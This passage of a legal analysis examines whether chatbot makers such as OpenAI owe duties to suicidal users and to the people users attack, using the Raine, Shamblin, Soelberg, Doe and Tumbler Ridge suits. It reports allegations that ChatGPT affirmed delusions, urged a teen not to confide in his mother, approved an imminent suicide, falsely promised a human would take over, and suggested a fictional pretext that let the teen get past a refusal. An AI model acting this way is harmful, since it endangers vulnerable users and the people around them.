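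The wording of Section 230 does not seem to cover a chatbot's output. A threat posted on Facebook is written by the user, but OpenAI's model composes ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during the argument in *Gonzalez*, saying that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or analysing what others have written. Volokh also thinks that Section 230 probably does not protect AI companies for text that their systems compose.

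The contrary argument is that the information originally came from other people. The law professor Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu have argued that a language model is partly a platform for the content in its training data. A lawyer could add that users supply the prompts and, on Character.AI, often write the character descriptions. Courts have protected services that merely give users neutral tools, but not those that materially contribute to what makes the content unlawful.

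On that test, the defence is strongest when a chatbot reproduces a web page that someone else wrote. This would help OpenAI with some of the factual answers that Phoenix Ikner allegedly received before the Florida State University shooting, since the company says the information was publicly available. The defence is much weaker for encouragement. If a user writes that his mother is spying on him and the chatbot replies that he is right, the chatbot has confirmed the user's delusion, and the plaintiffs say that this confirmation caused the harm. The chatbot's training on other people's writing does not change this much, because human authors also learn from what others write, and their sentences are still their own.

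A company that invokes both the First Amendment and Section 230 has to keep its arguments consistent. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. A chatbot maker that adopted FIRE's argument about developers' expression would face the same objection. Relying on users' rights avoids this problem, because users may have a right to receive words regardless of who wrote them. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies favours this approach partly because it could still deny being the publisher if someone sued it for defamation.

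Character Technologies does not seem to have relied on Section 230 in *Garcia*. According to Calvert, it sought dismissal mainly on free speech grounds and by arguing that its app was not a product. OpenAI did raise Section 230 as a defence when it answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025, but no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the statute covers a chatbot's encouragement.

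## Who owes a duty of care to a user at risk of suicide?

A plaintiff suing for negligence who overcomes the free-speech defences must still show that the maker owed the user a duty of care. American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers. A man on a dock who watches a passer-by drown without throwing the lifebelt beside him is not liable for the death. If he had loosened the railing the passer-by fell through, he would be liable, because everyone must take reasonable care not to put other people in danger.

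In *Weirum v. RKO General*, a case about a radio contest, California's Supreme Court distinguished making a person's danger worse from failing to help him. This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots because one conversation can involve both. Suppose a user writes that he plans to kill himself tonight. A chatbot that expresses sympathy and changes the subject has failed to help him, while one that praises the plan has made his danger worse. Advising him not to tell his mother also makes his danger worse, because she might have stopped him, though it may look like another failure to help.

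A California appeal court dealt with a similar problem in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). A man ran into a bar and said someone was threatening a customer in the saloon across the road. He asked the bartender to call the police or let him use the phone. The bartender allegedly refused both, and the attacker shot the customer dead. The court held that the bartender had a duty to make the call or let the man make it, even though the bartender had no relationship with the victim.

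### Special relationships and promises of help

Some relationships carry a duty to help. Hospitals must protect their patients and jailers must protect their prisoners, largely because the weaker party depends on the stronger. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. The court looked for dependence on one side and control on the other, and said that such a duty covers a limited community, not the general public. Even where the relationship exists, a court can limit the duty for policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants.

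A heavy ChatGPT user may depend on the chatbot, and OpenAI profits if he subscribes. But OpenAI controls only the conversation, and its hundreds of millions of users are hardly a limited community. A plaintiff could answer that the duty would cover only users who have disclosed a plan to kill themselves. Massachusetts's highest court set a similar limit in *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), holding that a university must take reasonable steps to protect a student if it actually knows of a recent suicide attempt or a stated plan. MIT's staff had known of neither, so the student's family lost. No court seems to have decided whether a company knows about a plan that its software has recorded but no employee has read.

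Someone who voluntarily starts to help another person can also take on a duty of care. A passer-by who starts to pull a drowning man ashore must take reasonable care, and is liable if he leaves the man worse off or if the man relied on him and lost another chance of rescue. OpenAI scans messages for signs of self-harm, but a user who does not know about the scanning cannot rely on it. A specific promise of help is a better basis for liability, because someone who believes it might stop looking for help elsewhere. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told him in his last conversation that a human was taking over, but replied when he asked that it could not arrange this.

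### Counsellor, friend, book or machine?

The main obstacle to a duty to prevent suicide in California is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, had discussed his depression with pastors at his church in Los Angeles. After a suicide attempt in March 1979, he told two of the pastors in hospital that he was sorry he had survived. They did not tell his doctors, and he killed himself less than three weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

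The state's Supreme Court ruled for the church. It held that a counsellor who is not a therapist has no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional, even if the suicide is foreseeable. Earlier decisions had imposed duties on hospitals and psychiatrists, but those defendants had been treating the patient, often in custody. The court feared that liability would discourage people from offering informal help. It also noted that the pastors had encouraged Nally to see doctors, and that several had examined him. Justice Kaufman agreed with the result but thought that the pastors did owe Nally a minimal duty to advise him to get medical care, and had met it.

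*Nally* helps OpenAI much more against a claim that ChatGPT should have referred a user to a doctor or told someone about him than against a claim that it encouraged him to die. The Nallys also alleged that the church's teaching made their son worse, and that claim failed for lack of evidence. The court's sympathy for informal helpers is also harder to extend to a company that sells subscriptions. Shamblin's parents also accuse OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence, a claim that McGuireWoods (2025) calls unconventional. If a court accepted it, OpenAI could hardly rely on *Nally*, whose rule is for people who are not therapists.

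The other comparisons each fit part of a conversation. A friend has no general duty to rescue, but Michelle Carter's conviction shows that a friend can be criminally liable for urging someone to commit suicide. A book's publisher gives every reader the same text and never learns which readers are in danger, whereas ChatGPT composes its replies after the user has disclosed a plan. A manufacturer must design a machine with reasonable care for all foreseeable users, even if it has no special relationship with them. But that duty does not require a carmaker to call the police about a drunk driver, even if the car could detect one.

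For most of these suits, the best comparison is between the AI system and a machine, because the maker then has a duty not to build something that encourages suicide. Plaintiffs need to compare the system to a counsellor only for the more ambitious claim that the maker should have alerted someone. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that Sewell Setzer's mother had not alleged any legal duty, according to George Mason University (2026), but Judge Conway let the negligence claim proceed. Florida recognises a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, which is easier for plaintiffs to show than a special relationship.

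### Raine v. OpenAI

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raine family in October 2025, gives the fullest public account of how such conversations allegedly developed. Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and numb. In December he wrote that it was calming to know he could kill himself, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". From January it discussed methods with him. His parents say that he told it of four suicide attempts in two weeks in March and April 2025, and that ChatGPT never ended the conversation or alerted anyone.

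The messages about Adam's family best support a claim that ChatGPT made the danger worse. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly answered that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. It told him it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to his mother. When he wanted to leave something in his room so somebody would find it and stop him, it asked him not to. Under the reasoning in *Soldano*, this is more than a failure to rescue, because Adam was looking for a rescuer and the chatbot allegedly discouraged him from finding one.

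Adam died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him he did not owe anyone his survival, offered to help with a suicide note and, in his last hours, answered technical questions about his preparations. Their lawyers date the offer to help with the note to five days before his death in one passage and to the day before in another, so a court will need the original timestamps.

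According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Yet the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

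If the software produced those scores at the time, they are strong evidence that OpenAI had the information it needed to act. But the lawyers describe what an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed", which suggests that nobody ran that analysis while Adam was alive. The public record does not show which scores OpenAI already had and which the lawyers obtained later with the same tools. Scores obtained later would show only that OpenAI could have detected the danger.

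The family also blames decisions OpenAI made before Adam's crisis. OpenAI once required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model instead to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care. The lawyers say that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300. The rise is weak evidence that the changes in guidelines affected his use, because his crisis was deepening over the same months.

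The test results are better evidence. GPT-4o had scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time, but it scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, but based on the complaint, the family can reasonably ask why OpenAI did not run the multi-turn test before release.

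OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI added that he had broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards.

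The 100 suggestions matter, but they would count for less if other messages helped Adam hide what he was doing. He got past one refusal by saying that he was building a character, but his parents allege that ChatGPT had already suggested fiction as a possible reason for his questions. OpenAI's terms are a weak defence against a 16-year-old, because California lets minors disaffirm most contracts. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's best argument on causation, but they weaken its position on duty because he told ChatGPT about them, which made the danger easier to foresee.

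*Raine* is now one of the coordinated cases before Judge Schulman. The San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused them but still required both sides to negotiate over unresolved requests for evidence. No judge or jury appears to have decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty or breached it.

### An adult user: Shamblin v. OpenAI

Zane Shamblin died in July 2025 at 23. His parents' suit is one of seven listed in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), all filed on 6 November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and talked with him for more than four hours in a final conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that around 4 a.m., when he indicated it was time to end his life, ChatGPT told him that he had done good and should rest easy.

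If ChatGPT wrote that, it expressed approval of an imminent suicide, and the duty not to make a danger worse protects adults as well as children. Shamblin's age matters more to which precautions his parents can argue OpenAI should have taken. An age check or parental controls would not have applied to him, and a duty to alert his parents would conflict with his privacy. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a patient's parents that she might kill herself. It would be odd to require more of OpenAI than of a user's own psychiatrist. His parents can more easily argue that OpenAI should have stopped ChatGPT from expressing approval, or connected Shamblin to a person as it had allegedly promised.

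Shamblin's parents and three other families base their negligence claims partly on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They would have to prove deliberate conduct, which is also hard for prosecutors. Only the Shamblins also allege manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. That claim may be more useful, because involuntary manslaughter requires gross carelessness but not intent to kill.

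### How many users are at risk, and how much care is reasonable?

A maker that owes a duty must take reasonable care, but it need not prevent every death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The number may also have changed, because the estimate is more than a year old and OpenAI has replaced the models then in use.

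The number of false alarms depends mainly on how many users are not at risk. If *N* is the number of users, *p* the share at risk and *f* the share of everyone else whom the detector wrongly flags, the detector raises *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* false alarms. If it flags a share *s* of those at risk, it raises *N* × *p* × *s* correct alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of the 1.2 million people at risk, which is 1,080,000, and misses 120,000. The table shows the number of alarms in a week at three false-alarm rates. The last column is based on a trained person spending ten minutes on each alarm and working 40 hours a week.

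| Share of other users wrongly flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,988,000 | 12% | 37,800 |
| 0.1% | 798,800 | 57% | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 79,880 | 93% | 4,800 |

A jury could reasonably decide that OpenAI did not have to employ 37,800 people to read mostly harmless conversations. The staffing in the other two rows is more manageable, given that Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2020. OpenAI therefore could not rely on its number of users alone and would have to show how accurate its detector was.

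A detector can also look for a pattern over several weeks. If an ordinary user has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, and the errors are independent, the chance of false alarms in three successive weeks is one in a million. That would leave about 800 false alarms among ChatGPT's users. The detector would still catch 73% of the people who remained at risk for all three weeks, but only after three weeks. In reality the errors would not be independent, because a novelist writing about suicide might trigger an alarm every week. Even so, if the complaint in *Raine* is accurate, the pattern there was unusually clear, because the number of flagged messages rose for months.

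Even when an alarm is correct, the user is seldom about to die. The World Health Organization estimated that about nine people in every 100,000 died by suicide in 2021. At that rate, roughly 1,400 of any 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week, compared with the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who showed signs of planning or intent. If the police were sent to all 1.2 million, nearly every visit would be a mistake, and a police visit can itself be dangerous. A court could more reasonably expect OpenAI to change how the model replies.

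The Raines want OpenAI to verify ages, give parents control over children's accounts and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). To do the last of these, software only has to work out what the user is asking for, not whether the user is suicidal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's argument that ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted material. This helps to show that OpenAI could build firm refusals, but not that it could recognise every disguised question about suicide.

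*Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, an article by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, notes that OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress after the Raines sued. Families whose children died later can argue that the company already had clear notice of the danger. Mathias Habib, who was 15, died in April 2026. According to Focal News, his father alleges that ChatGPT agreed that month to schedule social media posts to appear after the boy's death. If the boy's request was that explicit, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the warning signs were too subtle to detect.

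### Did the conversations cause the death?

A plaintiff normally has to prove that the death would not have happened but for the defendant's fault. In California, jurors decide whether the fault was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed more than trivially to the harm. It need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat his parents' case by themselves. But under California's standard jury instructions, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Plaintiffs therefore still have to prove but-for causation, except in unusual cases where either of two causes would have been enough on its own.

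Even if a chatbot increases the risk of suicide, a family may find it difficult to prove that it caused their relative's death. Suppose that two in every 1,000 users in a particular crisis would kill themselves after talking to a careful chatbot, and three in every 1,000 after talking to a sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot would then have caused one in three of the deaths among its users. No family could prove from these figures alone that it probably caused their relative's death, because the chance in each case is only 33%. The chance would exceed 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk. There is no reliable figure of this kind for ChatGPT, so families have to rely on evidence about the individual.

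Adam had told ChatGPT that he planned to wait until the first day of the school year, which was months away. His parents can argue that he was still undecided and that something in the conversations brought the date forward. OpenAI can answer that he had already decided and that something outside the conversations may have changed the date.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, which relieves a careless defendant of liability. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court kept that rule for negligence where the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. The defendant can still be liable if the negligence produced a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse. The court also allowed liability where the defendant intentionally caused serious mental distress that was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals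 and jails are another exception because their duty includes preventing suicide.

The *Tate* rule is awkward for families because the more calmly and carefully a user planned with the chatbot, the more easily its maker can argue that he was in control of himself. Adam's repeated attempts and his wish for someone to stop him suggest a less settled state of mind. A psychiatrist would have to explain whether he could control the impulse and whether ChatGPT had helped produce it.

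The rule makes little sense when the risk of suicide is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. If OpenAI had a duty not to let its chatbot encourage a suicidal boy, his suicide is what the duty was meant to prevent. Many American courts now ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct negligent, which is also the test in the more recent Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In England, the House of Lords took a similar view in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), holding an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after a factory accident.

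Chat logs would help a jury answer some of these questions because they can prove what ChatGPT wrote, when, and what the user had told it by then. A complete log would also show how often ChatGPT offered help and what it wrote after each offer. OpenAI submitted transcripts in *Raine* under seal, so the public cannot yet check either side's choice of excerpts.

A chat log cannot prove that a user believed what he read, or that he told the chatbot the truth. It also leaves out what he saw on other websites, what he said to friends and what happened at home. Engineers can replay the conversation with a safer model to see how that model tends to respond, but the replay can't show how the user would have replied. After a few turns, the real conversation would probably have differed from the replay.

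### Dividing the responsibility

Others may also have owed the user a duty. Where one company develops the model and another runs the app, the developer usually knows more about the model's general faults and decides how it is trained and tested. The app company usually knows more about the user. It can see his age and the length of the conversation, and can put him in touch with a human. Each company should answer for the risks it could control. Google's possible liability in *Garcia* depended on closer involvement than supplying a model. OpenAI filled both roles in *Raine* and *Shamblin*, so it cannot pass the blame to a separate developer.

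A school can owe a duty once it learns that a pupil is in danger. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), a 13-year-old girl had told friends that she intended to kill herself. Two school counsellors questioned her, but she denied it, and they did not tell her parents. Maryland's highest court held that counsellors must use reasonable means to prevent a suicide when they know a pupil intends it. The decision conflicts with the spirit of *Nally*, although a school's responsibility for children partly explains the difference. A school that gives pupils a chatbot and receives its safety alerts would have more reason to act than one whose pupils use ChatGPT at home.

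A treating clinician owes the clearest duty, because assessing the risk of suicide is part of the job. But a patient may confide in a chatbot instead, leaving the clinician with less information. Parents must take reasonable care of their children, and OpenAI may argue that the Raines missed warning signs. The complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had tried to show his mother an injury and that she had said nothing. Blaming his parents would be unattractive to a jury if ChatGPT had also advised him on hiding the injury, as they allege. At the time, ChatGPT had no parental controls that could have warned them.

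Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility among these people by percentage. California applies it to negligence and strict product liability, and jurors can assign a share to the user. They would judge a child by what they could expect of a child of similar age and experience, but would hold Shamblin to the adult standard. If parents were careless, their share of the fault reduces their own damages. Yaghoubtil, a lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, says courts have not yet tested how to divide fault between AI companies and their users.

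Suppose a jury values a family's loss at $10 million, with $1 million for financial losses and $9 million for the loss of the user's love and companionship. It assigns 50% of the fault to the model's developer, 30% to the app company and 20% to the user. In a California negligence case, the user's share reduces the financial damages to $800,000, and the family can collect all of that from either company. Each company owes only its own share of the $9 million, which is $4.5 million for the developer and $2.7 million for the app company. If the app company cannot pay, the family may lose the $2.7 million.

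Strict liability could produce a different result. California courts have held that companies in the same chain of distribution for a defective product cannot divide the damages among themselves in this way. If that rule applied, the family could collect the full $8 million from the developer. When a small app company fails, who bears the loss may therefore depend on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

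How much fault a court should assign to the user is uncertain when the defendant had a duty to protect him from himself. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to reduce the damages of a hospital patient who had injured herself, because the hospital had a duty to prevent the injury. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (2000), the House of Lords held the police liable for the suicide of a man in a police cell, but halved the damages because he had been of sound mind. An American jury that saw ChatGPT as a carer would have good reason to follow *Cowan*, while one that saw it as a dangerous machine might assign some of the fault to an adult user.

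## Who owes a duty to the people a user may attack?

Unlike a user who harms himself, the people a user attacks usually have no dealings with the company that runs the chatbot, and they are suing it over somebody else's crime. American courts start from the rule that nobody has to control another adult's conduct or warn the people he might hurt. A train passenger who overhears a stranger planning a murder may have a moral duty to call the police, but the victim's family cannot sue him for keeping quiet.

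California makes two exceptions to the general rule that there is no duty to protect people from a third party. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who sexually abused young athletes, the state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show either that the defendant helped create the danger or that it had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. A claim that ChatGPT convinced a man that his mother was his enemy falls under the first exception, while a claim that OpenAI should have phoned the police depends on a special relationship. The main precedent for the second kind of claim is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which arose from a murder in Berkeley.

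### Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, allegedly told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he would kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. They detained him briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

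Tarasoff's parents sued. *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976) held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. This is a duty to protect, though lawyers often call it a duty to warn, and warning the victim is only one way to meet it. Moore, the therapist, had told the police, but the court still let the parents argue that he should have done more. The police owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, the patient who killed her.

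In Tarasoff, the American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. Justice Tobriner answered that they need only exercise the skill normal in their profession, and that Moore, the psychologist in the case, had predicted the killing. He accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings and break some confidences, but thought the lives they might save justified this. The case had reached him on a demurrer, a challenge to whether the alleged facts supported a legal claim, so he did not decide whether anyone had been careless.

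California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A Florida appeal court went further in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) and declined to follow *Tarasoff* at all. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999) that a hospital owed no duty to a four-year-old whom a former patient had murdered, because nobody could have identified her beforehand.

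### What would have to be true of a chatbot's maker?

To apply *Tarasoff* to a company such as OpenAI, a plaintiff would have to show that:

- the company's relationship with the user was enough like a therapist's to create a duty to other people;
- the company knew that the user was dangerous, or should have known by some recognised standard;
- it could identify the person in danger, or at least a small group;
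- it could reasonably have done something that would probably have prevented the attack.

Users confide in ChatGPT, and OpenAI can read what they write, change how the model replies or close their accounts. It has no other power over them, but a therapist also has little power over an outpatient. The closest decision so far favours the companies. In 2017 a man in Cleveland announced on Facebook that he intended to commit murder, and minutes later he shot Robert Godwin, a stranger. An Ohio appeal court held in 2020 that Facebook had no special relationship with the killer and therefore no duty to warn anyone. A chatbot's maker has a weaker defence than Facebook, because its product replies to the user and may have discussed the plan with him for weeks.

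A court would also struggle to say what the company should have known. Therapists have training, licences and textbooks, and another therapist can testify about what a competent one would have noticed. Chatbot companies have no shared standard for reading threats, so a jury would have to rely largely on each company's own rules, which would let a company reduce its liability by writing weak ones.

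Requiring an identifiable victim makes more sense for therapists than for chatbots. The court in *Thompson* thought a warning to a whole neighbourhood would do little good. But a call to the police can help even when the caller does not know whom the user might attack, because the police can visit the user and check whether he has a gun.

### The Florida State University suits

The people suing over the Florida State University shooting have so far produced the least evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger in advance. OpenAI says it identified Phoenix Ikner's account only after the attack. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. According to Law360, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting. The court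 does not appear to have ruled by early December. Two other complaints in the federal court in Tallahassee, *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and *Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

OpenAI's argument about duty is strong if the plaintiffs rely on its failure to call the police. Florida has been less willing than California to hold therapists liable for their patients' crimes, and anyone on a large campus could have been a victim. Its argument about knowledge is harder to win on a motion to dismiss. If discovery shows that a monitoring program flagged Ikner's account before the shooting, OpenAI will have to explain what happened to the alert.

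The plaintiffs do not need to show a special relationship to claim that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly, because Florida's zone-of-risk test concerns the defendant's own conduct. But they would then have to prove that ChatGPT's answers had that effect, and OpenAI says anyone could have found the same facts online.

### Soelberg and Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in California state court, where the case is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. His estate sued in federal court about three weeks after hers did. The federal complaint alleges, according to The Answer San Diego, that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that people he knew wanted to kill him. ChatGPT also allegedly confirmed his belief that his mother was spying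 on him and eventually convinced him that she was trying to kill him. The state complaint alleges that ChatGPT also persuaded him he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

Adams was easy to identify, because the alleged delusion was about her. But the published accounts of the suits do not mention any employee who had read the conversations before she died, so a claim that OpenAI should have warned her would depend on what its software recorded. Her estate's stronger claim is that ChatGPT helped to create the danger. A friend who spent months assuring a psychotic man that his mother was plotting against him would have done much more than fail to warn her.

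California precedents still give OpenAI two arguments. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. An appeal court held that Apple owed the family no duty to stop people from using the app while driving. In *Trear v. Sills* (1999), a father said that a therapist had led his daughter to believe, falsely, that he had abused her. Another appeal court held that the therapist owed him no duty. The court worried that therapists would serve their patients badly if they also had to protect the people their patients accused.

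Neither case closely resembles Soelberg's. ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg a reason to hurt someone, while FaceTime only distracted the driver. The father in *Trear* complained of a false accusation, not a physical attack, and the court in *Tarasoff* had already put a victim's safety above a therapist's loyalty to the patient. A rule against confirming a paranoid user's belief that his mother intends to kill him would also not make ChatGPT less useful to him.

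On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit. The order addressed only the *Colorado River* doctrine, which occasionally lets a federal court stand aside for a similar case in a state court. It did not consider any of the issues above or decide who was liable.

In the federal suit, Soelberg's estate is claiming on behalf of the killer, which creates a difficulty that the state suit avoids. An American jury could reduce the damages for his share of the fault, and an English court might reject such a claim altogether. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with schizophrenia had killed her mother and pleaded guilty to manslaughter. The health trust responsible for her care later admitted negligence, but the UK Supreme Court refused to compensate her for the consequences of her own crime.

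### Doe v. OpenAI

As far as the public record shows, nobody outside OpenAI had complained to it beforehand about the users in the suits over the shootings. A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe says she did complain to the company about her ex-boyfriend. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes him as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe, with GPT-4o's encouragement, that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". ChatGPT allegedly wrote dozens of mock-clinical reports about her, including one that rated his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

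On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it apologised and restored the account. He then sent its safety team a series of frantic emails, one linking to a report that named Doe. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him. A support agent replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. His messages turned into death threats. In January police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April 2026 it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

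Doe did not have the user's chat logs when she sued, so Edelson PC relied on emails and on documents he had sent her. The complaint's introduction suggests that the employee who restored the account in August overlooked a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but its only dated evidence for that title is a screenshot from late September. The August alert may also have had nothing to do with Doe. Her own email is much stronger evidence, because in it she told OpenAI who was in danger and from whom. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That statement is hard to reconcile with the agent's reply in November, unless OpenAI meant only the news of the user's release.

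Doe wanted OpenAI to cut off the user's access to its chatbot. A warning would have done little for her because she already knew that he was dangerous. Her first claim is therefore negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver he knows is drunk. The rule suits her facts well because OpenAI allegedly restored the user's access after deciding that he had misused the chatbot. OpenAI can reply that courts have applied the rule to physical objects such as cars and guns, and that an angry man can write cruel reports without a chatbot. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) lists her other theories, including a design claim that GPT-4o created a foreseeable risk of reinforcing delusions about "identifiable individuals". That wording likens her to the identifiable victim in *Tarasoff*.

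Judge Harold Kahn granted Doe a temporary restraining order on 13 April, four days after she sued. He required OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, and to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had to do little to comply, because it had already suspended the account. A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure and does not decide liability. Doe also wanted OpenAI to warn everyone identified as a target in the logs, but the order's reported terms did not include this.

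### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest evidence that a company knew of a danger comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI confirmed soon afterwards that it had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the killings, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

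In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

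The plaintiffs, by contrast, allege that two employees who reviewed the case thought she posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). According to Reuters reporters Jones and Jones, the families in the first seven suits also accuse OpenAI's leaders of staying silent because a report would have revealed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT and might have endangered a stock market flotation worth nearly $1 trillion. The families do not have to prove that motive to win in negligence, though it could support punitive damages.

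Faculty and students who were at the school filed 30 more suits in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The British Columbia government sued later that month, asserting that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). By November there were 41 suits, including one by the school district. The province wants support for rebuilding the community, including a new school (Government of British Columbia, 2026). It may have more trouble than the families, because American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer.

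Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the duty that *Tarasoff* created. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. McIntyre reports that OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all the suits and also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

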